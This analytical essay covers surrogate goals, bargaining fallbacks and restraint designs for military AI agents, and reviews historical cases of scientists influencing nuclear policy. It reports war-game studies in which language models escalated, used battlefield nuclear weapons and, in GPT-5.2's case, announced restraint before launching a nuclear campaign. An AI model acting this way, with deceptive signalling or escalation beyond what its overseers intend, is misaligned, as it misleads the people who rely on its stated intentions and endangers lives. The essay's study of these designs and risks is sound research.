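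Many officials would rather have an agent that never gives in. If a rival believes the agent will never give in, it has no reason to make a threat, and the target loses nothing. If the rival doesn't believe it, the target loses the full 100. With these numbers, the policy beats the surrogate goal only if the rival is more than 52 percent likely to believe it. But a state can also give a surrogate goal to an agent that refuses every demand, so that a rival can test the agent's resolve with a harmless threat. A ministry can therefore benefit without making its agents more willing to give in.

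A surrogate goal helps only against a threatener that gains nothing from the harm it threatens. A state that bombs an air base to win a war gains from the destruction itself, so scuttling its own drones would be no substitute. Rivalry causes a milder form of the same problem. If the threatener counts half of the target's losses as its own gain, the threat to the port is worth 80 to it and the harmless threat only 70. The threatener would then prefer the harmless threat only if the target's agent conceded to threats against the port less than 60 percent of the time. The design is therefore weakest between states that most want to weaken each other.

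### Equal responses and equal costs

The agent has to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it conceded to harmless threats only 70 percent of the time, the threatener would expect to gain 39 from each one instead of 46 and would go back to threatening the port. If it conceded 90 percent of the time, the threatener would expect to gain 53 and might make threats more often. In that case, the target would lose an average of 54 per threat instead of 68, so threats would have to become about 26 percent more common to cancel the benefit.

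The threatener must also lose the same amount from carrying out either threat, including any losses from retaliation. Suppose that destroying the port would provoke a counterattack, bringing the threatener's total losses to 250. It would expect −2 from making that threat, so it would not make it. Scuttling drones worth 10 provokes no counterattack, so the threatener would expect 46 from that threat, and the target would go from losing nothing to losing 48. A state that relies on deterrence would have to limit the surrogate goal to harmless acts that would make the rival lose as much as it would from a real attack, including the counterattack.

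Finally, the added goal must not change the agent's other behavior. If a military agent learned to care about the loss of a rival's drones and began protecting them from storms, it would waste its owner's resources.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond equally to both threats without such side effects. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The harmful threat is to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant, and the harmless one is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario. They compared four methods:

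- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning on examples that taught the model to answer harmless threats as it would answer harmful ones
- a three-step procedure, in which one prompt detects a harmless threat, a second rewrites it as the corresponding harmful threat, and a third answers the rewritten version
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

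Fine-tuning made the responses to the two threats most similar, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure leaves the original threat out of the input to the answering step. This matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless.

To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but the model could stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not. The simple prompt also lowered some scores on general ability tests. Claude 3 Opus, for example, did worse mostly because it refused more questions.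 The three-step procedure barely affected these scores, so the researchers favor it overall.

These results show that the idea can work in simple cases, but a ministry would need much more evidence. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far behind today's best, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the researchers added a surrogate goal, strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could run their other tests.

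A state facing a real ultimatum can also do more than accept or refuse. It could evacuate the port, move its ships or call on an ally, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be when the threat is only to scuttle drones. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this problem and the problem of disputes that draw in a third party, but leave both to later work.

### A fallback for failed bargaining

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in agents' behavior that leaves no side worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies another, in which two programs can bargain without restraint but share a fallback in case they fail to agree.

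In one illustration, two assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different times, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing. A program with a fallback first works out what would happen if both sides bargained normally. If they would fail to agree, and both programs name the same better outcome, each program does what that outcome requires of it. Otherwise, it bargains normally.

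A rival gains nothing by forcing a breakdown to reach the fallback, because the fallback here is the third time, which gives each side 1, the same as accepting the other side's favorite. This addresses a general's possible worry that a rival would bargain harder if it knew about the fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player, by its own expectations, does at least as well with some program of this kind, provided it is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Two navies could apply this in a disputed strait by having both sides' ships withdraw whenever the agents would otherwise collide.

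A fallback works only if the rival's agent has a matching one, whereas one side can adopt a surrogate goal alone. Still, a state gives up little by adopting a fallback first, because its agent bargains as before with any opponent that lacks a matching one.

### How secrecy weakens self-protecting designs

A rival will switch to harmless threats only if it believes that the agent treats them like harmful ones. The owner has a reason to lie about this. If the rival threatens to scuttle its drones and the agent secretly ignores such threats, the owner loses nothing instead of 48, while the rival loses 10. A public announcement is therefore weak evidence, and the rival has little other evidence when the design is classified.

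Even a rival that fully believes in the surrogate goal is indifferent between harmful and harmless threats. To compensate for some distrust, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent slightly or much less likely to concede to harmful ones. The table below applies this to the port example, assuming that an agent with a fake surrogate goal ignores harmless threats and concedes to harmful ones 80 percent of the time.

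| Agent's chance of conceding to a harmful threat | How sure the rival must be that the goal is real | Target's result if the rival makes the harmful threat anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 99% | −68.4 |
| 0.70 | 89% | −72 |
| 0.60 | 80% | −76 |

If the rival has less trust in the design, the agent has to resist harmful threats more firmly, and the target suffers more if the rival makes them anyway. Even the firmest agent in the table requires the rival to be 80 percent sure of the design, and a hostile intelligence service that cannot inspect the system would find it hard to be that confident.

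Theorists mostly set this difficulty aside. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each side can read the other's program exactly, and leave weaker assumptions to future work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions in military use will lead to catastrophic escalation. Even a treaty inspector with the model's weights could not predict what it would do in a crisis.

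A state might get around part of the problem by disclosing only part of the system. The rival needs to know that the agent treats both threats alike, but not how often it concedes or what it would fight for. The three-step procedure handles these matters in separate steps, so a ministry could in principle show a rival the detection and rewriting steps and keep the answering step secret. It would still have to prove that it had deployed the system it showed.

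### Designs that restrain their owner

A ministry gives up more if its agent may not make threats, commit itself irreversibly or escalate beyond a fixed level. Suppose two states are equally likely to be the one that can threaten the other, the payoffs are those of the port example, and neither state uses surrogate goals. A state that still makes threats expects 46 when it is the threatener, and either state expects −68 when it is the target. The average payoffs for each pair of policies are as follows, with the first state's payoff listed first.

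| | Second state makes threats | Second state forgoes threats |
|---|---|---|
| First state makes threats | −11, −11 | 23, −34 |
| First state forgoes threats | −34, 23 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both states are better off when neither makes threats than when both do, but each gains by making them whatever the other does. If only one state gives up threats, its payoff falls from −11 to −34, so it has good reason to reject the design unless its rival accepts the same limit and each can verify that the other complies.

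A surrogate goal doesn't have this problem. If both states keep making threats but have working surrogate goals, each expects a payoff of −1 instead of −11. That is most of the benefit of a mutual ban on threats, and each state gets its share of the improvement even if the other doesn't adopt a surrogate goal.

Strong states have less interest in restraint. With these payoffs, a state that expects to be the threatener in more than about 60 percent of disputes does better when both sides make threats than when neither does. Such a state has no reason to object to a rival's surrogate goal, which leaves it no worse off, but it would reject even a fair and verified ban.

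Some limits on an agent don't limit the state that owns it. If an agent needs a minister's approval to issue an ultimatum, the government can still issue one. The limit only prevents the agent from committing the government to something the government did not choose, much as locks on nuclear weapons keep a government's own forces from using them without authority. A ministry has selfish reasons to want this kind of control, and developers who call it "restraint" may make it sound like a bigger sacrifice than it is.

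### Restraint in simulated crises

Whether officials think AI agents need restraining will depend partly on how those agents behave in war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large tests. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions each day. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored escalation by giving −2 points for a peaceful step such as disarmament, 4 for posturing, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear one.

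Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 percent. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on the wording of the prompts.

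Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful-start scenario with one small model, Mistral 7B, and found that adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57 percent. Making the model's word choices less random reduced it by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But an officer who can make an agent calmer with a few dozen words can presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. A general would also want to know first whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, which the study did not measure.

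*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did measure who won. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with battlefield nuclear use starting at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended.

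| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly.

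GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to self-restraining designs. In open-ended games against other models, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games. With a deadline approaching, it made extreme nuclear threats and won six of eight games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign. A rival judging it by its record would have wrongly expected more restraint, so past behavior is also poor proof that a secret design is real.

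The rules of the game partly produced this result, so it does not prove that restraint loses, though a planner could read it that way. Territory shifted toward whichever side escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a cautious player could hardly do well. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The practical danger is that a ministry might choose its agents by counting wins in similar games, and would then reject careful agents because of the scoring rules.

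There is also reason to doubt that the models' aggression reflects good strategy. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear war games, argues that such experiments are evidence about language models, not human leaders. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their more cautious private discussions are not in the training data. If this explanation is right, an uncorrected model would give a president more aggressive advice than the president's own experts would, and a ministry would have good reason to correct it.

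Models are much less extreme when researchers ask for a single recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries as the decision-maker, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The models answered single multiple-choice questions and could not negotiate or ask for more information, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

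For a ministry, the most useful finding is that the advice was unstable. Models given the same crisis question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander would not want an adviser whose view on nuclear threats changes when asked again. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more careful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

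### What American policy already requires

US policy already includes some limits on AI agents, mostly ones that keep commanders in charge. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment over the use of force. It also requires a weapon to break off an engagement or ask for further instructions if it cannot complete the engagement as its commander intended. Officials wrote these rules to prevent accidents and loss of control, which endanger their own side.

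The directive's reach is unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. A rule about weapons may not cover an agent that drafts ultimatums or recommends targets, because the agent fires nothing itself. The text may also have changed since Trump's June order to update it. By July, a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the committee's vote did not make them law.

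Policy on nuclear weapons is firmer. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions. These statements don't cover the advice that leads up to those decisions. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne said that nobody is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists.

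Human control causes a particular problem for surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal concedes to a harmless threat because it is designed to care about the threatened act. A commander who reviews the case sees only that a rival is threatening to scuttle its own drones. Refusing does no harm and keeps an asset worth 60, so the commander will refuse. The rival can foresee this and will threaten the port instead. A politician would also struggle to explain to voters why the country gave up territory under such a threat.

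Surrogate goals are therefore better suited to disputes in which agents act without approval for each step, such as fast exchanges between cyber defenses, than to the grave decisions that governments reserve for people. A government could use them for those decisions only by binding itself in advance not to overrule the agent, which would conflict with its policy of human control.

Agents may come to handle more disputes by themselves. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A December memo set near-term deadlines for the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command could give researchers one office to approach about how autonomous systems should respond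 to threats, but it could also become a powerful lobby for faster systems with fewer checks.

### Which designs need persuasion or reciprocity

A security establishment has the most reason to adopt designs that make its own agents more obedient and predictable. Even an establishment with no sympathy for its rivals could want an agent that asks permission before making a threat, gives steady advice and stops when something goes wrong.

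| Design | What the state gives up | What adoption depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a commander before a threat or attack | Some speed | Extending existing weapons rules to agents that negotiate or advise |
| Steady advice in the same crisis | Very little | Tests that reveal the problem |
| A fallback for failed bargaining | Very little | A rival with a matching fallback |
| A surrogate goal | Some secrecy, and the freedom to refuse a harmless threat | Officials who understand it and a rival that believes in it |
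| A ban on threats or a ceiling on escalation | Bargaining power | A rival that accepts the same limit, and a way to check |
| Refusal of a commander's lawful order | Control over its own forces | Persuading officials to accept less control |

Security establishments would need persuading to adopt surrogate goals, even though these goals serve the state's own interests. The idea is unfamiliar and sounds absurd at first, and the published experiments are small. Researchers could make adoption more likely by testing surrogate goals in current models in military scenarios, and by showing that a state can prove its agent has such a goal without revealing the rest of the system. States that expect to receive more threats than they make have the most to gain, so a small country with a powerful neighbor might be a better first adopter than the Pentagon.

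A ban on threats or a ceiling on escalation needs reciprocity, and better arguments alone are unlikely to replace it. An official may understand such a limit and still reject it because they expect the rival to take advantage. Many models in the nuclear benchmark suggested a similar answer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of arms-control questions, all 14 answers that rejected them proposed conditional cooperation.

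Security establishments are least likely to accept an agent that refuses lawful orders. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for the opposite in the disputed clause on refusal rates. Officials might still accept a delay or a second confirmation before an irreversible step, because these leave the final decision with the commander.

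## What past attempts to persuade security establishments achieved

In 1945, American scientists began trying to persuade their government to limit nuclear weapons, which it owned and developed in secret. Their record is the best available guide to what technical experts could achieve if governments took charge of AI. They failed to prevent the atomic bombing of Japan or the development of the hydrogen bomb, but they persuaded the government to put locks on many of its nuclear weapons and may have helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

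### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. A month later, a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

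The Franck Report made one argument to officials who hoped for international control of the bomb and another to officials who did not. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start, because a new production method would give the country a large stockpile in five or six years. The second argument appealed only to national advantage, so moral disagreement can't fully explain why it failed. The report also estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

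Their advice came late and through a channel with little influence. The Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, had concluded on June 1 that the United States should bomb Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee also had its own Scientific Panel, whose four members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel thought no technical test would make Japan surrender, and the committee sided with the panel on June 21.

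Even these trusted advisers got only part of what they wanted. The Scientific Panel (1945) recommended that the United States tell the Soviet, French and Chinese governments about its work on atomic weapons before using them, and ask how they might cooperate. In July, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Franck committee, then tried to reach the president directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17 and signed by 69 colleagues, he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. According to Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, delayed the petition, and Truman may never have seen it. Mitchell adds that Groves suppressed a poll in which more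 than 80 percent of the scientists favored a demonstration. But that figure includes the 46 percent who chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, so it overstates support for a harmless demonstration.

Groves also wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to look for evidence against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* describes. Officials later sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, thinks officials used these lists to punish the signers.

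The scientists had better results after the war, when they could speak in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead. The scientists had helped change who was in charge, but the commission kept making bombs.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

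The General Advisory Committee had nearly all the access that the Chicago scientists had lacked. It was the statutory adviser to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and Oppenheimer chaired it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic one. Eight of the nine members met in Washington for a weekend. They questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department's chief policy planner, and all five commissioners joined them for part of the discussion.

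None of the eight supported the crash program, even though the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, warning that it might become "a weapon of genocide." Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if a rival cheated. The committee still recommended making more atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield.

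The committee's members also had a military argument, which *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, estimated that 30 atomic bombs could destroy any realistic target as well as one hydrogen bomb could. One hydrogen bomb would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought the new weapon would be only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed.

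The advice seemed to work at first. On November 9, the commissioners split three to two against the bomb. But Lewis Strauss, one of the two in the minority, lobbied for it along with the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon. The Joint Chiefs told the defense secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. Secretary of State Dean Acheson met Oppenheimer privately and afterwards asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Acheson still wanted to recommend that Truman put off any decision on producing the bombs, but he gave way to the defense secretary. Truman approved the project on January 31, 1950, in a seven-minute meeting.

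Some of the losing scientists blamed secrecy, since Truman had barred government advisers from speaking publicly about the bomb. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but about half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. An open debate might therefore have helped Fermi and Rabi's proposal more than the case for outright renunciation. Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision "virtually inevitable," given his inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his worries about Congress and the public.

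The committee had access and expertise, but so did its opponents. Officials who disliked Oppenheimer's advice could cite Teller's without having to judge the physics themselves. The bomb's supporters also had the simpler argument, that the United States could not let a rival have it alone. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb counted against him. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American in 1975, judged the committee's opposition "basically correct," 25 years after the decision.

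### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The early ones were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code. They addressed a problem members of Congress saw when they toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960. American nuclear weapons were sitting on allied aircraft, and sometimes only a single American sentry was there to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one.

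Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went on the tour and then asked engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, about a lock. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted, arguing that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose. Officials changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links to make the locks sound less restrictive.

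The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's June 1962 order to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The order adopted one of the options in a memo that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent eight days earlier, which is unusually direct evidence of expert influence. The congressional committee's call for action and Kennedy's own reasons for wanting firm control of weapons on allied soil also contributed. But without a working lock, Kennedy would have had to choose between removing the weapons and posting more guards.

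Putting the order into effect took much longer. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an order from March 1963, nine months after Kennedy's decision, that gave the project the highest national priority. In August 1963, the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, its new long-range missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). A letter from the Department of Defense (1964) shows that officials were still revising the installation schedule two years after the order and planned work into 1966. The Navy's submarine missiles had no equivalent lock for decades.

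Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the lock almost useless. The Air Force has denied this. Whoever is right, a safeguard can be installed but not operated properly, and its operators may be the people who opposed it.

The locks gave the president more power over US and allied forces but somewhat reduced readiness. They didn't require a treaty or Soviet cooperation, and the president could still use any weapon. The scientists had found a technical solution to a problem that political leaders already wanted to solve.

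### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defense sites each, and a 1974 agreement reduced that to one. Both governments gave up the chance to protect most of their own people, so the treaty is a much harder test of expert influence than the locks.

The scientists argued that missile defenses would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis and to build more warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defense that can shoot down 200, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the other side's warheads. The defense would be of little use against a full attack, but it could stop all 200 warheads the victim had left, so the side that struck first could avoid retaliation. Each side could also overwhelm the other's defense by building 200 more warheads. Many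 American officers found this thinking odd because it seemed to imply that a country should leave its own cities undefended.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a network of American experts developed this idea and brought it into government. He calls the network an "epistemic community," meaning people with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy goal. Some members became officials, including Wiesner, who had worked on a 1957 government study that convinced him there was no feasible way to protect the American people in a nuclear war. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the experts' theory as the basis for negotiations, and the idea then spread to the Soviet Union.

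The American part of this account is fairly well supported, because much of the argument took place in public. The Johnson administration planned a missile defense called Sentinel, with 17 sites across the United States. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favored missile defense, estimated that about 90 percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defense opposed it. Scientists testified against Sentinel in Congress, and in 1969 President Nixon replaced it with a plan that mainly protected missile silos. The Senate came within one vote of stopping that plan.

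The Soviet part is harder to establish. In 1957, Western and Soviet scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial talks on nuclear risks. Evangelista, in *Unarmed forces*, uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that such contacts at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checks this argument for the ABM Treaty one step at a time:

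- American scientists did not develop the idea at Pugwash. They already held it and set out to persuade their Soviet counterparts.
- There is good evidence that they persuaded some of them. In January 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic.
- Soviet scientists had the connections to reach top leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, but there is very little direct evidence that they raised the subject with them.
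- Soviet leaders used the scientists' argument in public and in talks with American officials. They may have believed it, or they may just have found it a convenient way to show that they were ready to negotiate.

### What state interests explain

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by states' power and interests, can account for much of the treaty without the scientists. Adler mentions other reasons for the Soviet leaders to sign a strategic arms agreement. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, and they wanted formal recognition as equals, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. At a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case against missile defenses. The Soviet government agreed to talks in June 1968, a few days after the US Senate voted to fund Sentinel. This timing suggests that the prospect of an American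 system may have mattered more than the theory.

Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have decided that missile defenses wouldn't work, in which case they would have signed anyway because they were giving up little. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. So even in the best-known success of unofficial nuclear diplomacy, there is about a 50% chance that the scientists made the difference.

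A doctoral student of arms control, commenting on Rani's article, cites historical work suggesting that many American nuclear policymakers never accepted parity with the Soviet Union and kept seeking an advantage. If so, officials signed the treaty without adopting the scientists' way of thinking, which would help explain why the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

State interests seem to explain when each proposal could succeed better than they explain what the governments agreed to. A government can want better relations or lower spending without concluding that it should limit defenses. With the locks too, the experts provided a specific option that officials had not thought of.

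| Proposal | What the government would give up | Did it need a rival's agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it | Surprise, and perhaps time | No | Rejected |
| Renounce the hydrogen bomb | A powerful new weapon | No | Rejected |
| Renounce it if others do too | The same weapon, with some protection against cheating | Yes | Not tried |
| Lock nuclear weapons | Some readiness | No | Adopted slowly and incompletely |
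| Limit missile defenses | Defenses that might not have worked | Yes | In force from 1972 to 2002 |

The two proposals that governments adopted gave leaders something they already wanted and required them to give up relatively little. Access alone does not explain which attempts succeeded, since the General Advisory Committee had better access than the Pugwash scientists but failed to persuade the government.

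### Why a few cases can't give a success rate

These four cases are famous, and famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose experts make 100 attempts to change military policy and ten succeed. If historians write about all ten successes but only ten of the 90 failures, a reader would conclude that half of all attempts work, when only 10 percent do. Almost any history of scientists' influence could have the same problem.

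Rani chose the ABM Treaty because it looked like a major success, and justifies the choice by arguing that a few big successes may account for most of the good that unofficial diplomacy does. That is a sensible reason for a donor to study the case, but the case is only evidence of the most such talks can achieve. Estimating what they typically achieve would require a list of all the major dialogues, including the ones that achieved nothing.

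Secrecy can also hide successes, because a ministry that quietly accepts an adviser's suggestion may leave no controversy for historians to find. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, names the privacy of the conferences as one obstacle to research on their influence. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during the Cold War but finds clear limits to what they achieved. The record shows that influence is possible and suggests what helps, but it doesn't show how often influence occurs.

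### Declarations and changed systems in military AI

Diplomacy on military AI has produced more statements than changes to weapons or software. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American government had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the main change was in China's public position. A State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment in May 2024.

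Unofficial contacts may have helped here too. American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and national security since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. But there was also official pressure at the time, and the effects of the two are even harder to separate than in the case of Pugwash because the governments' records are still closed.

The Lima statement has no inspections, deadlines or technical requirements, and neither government is known to have changed a system because of it. Like similar pledges, it does not cover the advice that leads up to a launch decision. It still has some value, because an official who opposes automating a nuclear system can now cite the president's own words.

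Broader talks have lost support among the major powers. In 2023, the American and Chinese governments both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed more detailed principles, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

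The two governments have made more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which would be a real change once it works, because officials could use it during a crisis. Their November understanding about human involvement in major military operations is still only a statement.

Kennedy's order on nuclear locks named the weapons it covered and asked for money, and the Pentagon then drew up a schedule for each weapon system. For AI agents, comparable evidence that a policy had been put into practice would be a contract clause, a test that every new model has to pass, or a record of officials rejecting an agent because it made threats without permission. A government that announces human control without taking any such step may be using the same agents as before.

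### What is different about AI

In 1945, almost everyone in the United States who understood the atomic bomb worked on a secret government project. A general could hold up Szilard's petition, and Szilard had no commercial product in which to show that his ideas worked. Most AI researchers now work for private companies or universities, so they can test how agents bargain, publish the results and put a better design into a product without asking a defense ministry.

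Some safeguards could also spread through the civilian market before any official considers them. A company doesn't want its AI purchasing agent to threaten a supplier without permission, much as Kennedy didn't want a pilot to arm a bomb without permission. If developers build a safeguard against this for ordinary customers, a ministry might get it by default. The scientists who wanted locks on bombs had to persuade a president, find the money and then retrofit existing weapons.

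Fast updates make both success and failure less permanent. The Pentagon was still scheduling the installation of its locks two years after Kennedy's order, but under its 30-day deadline for new AI models, a good design could reach military users in weeks and disappear in the next version. Persuading officials once would therefore not be enough, and a test that applies to every new version would last longer than a promise about the current one.

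Verification is harder for AI than it was for missile defenses. An anti-missile system needed large radars and launch sites, which satellites could photograph, and Fermi and Rabi expected instruments to detect a hydrogen bomb test. Rivals have no comparable way to observe how a secret AI agent responds to an ultimatum. The ABM Treaty is therefore encouraging evidence that rivals can be persuaded that mutual restraint is in their interest, but it is little help in judging whether they could check each other's AI agents.

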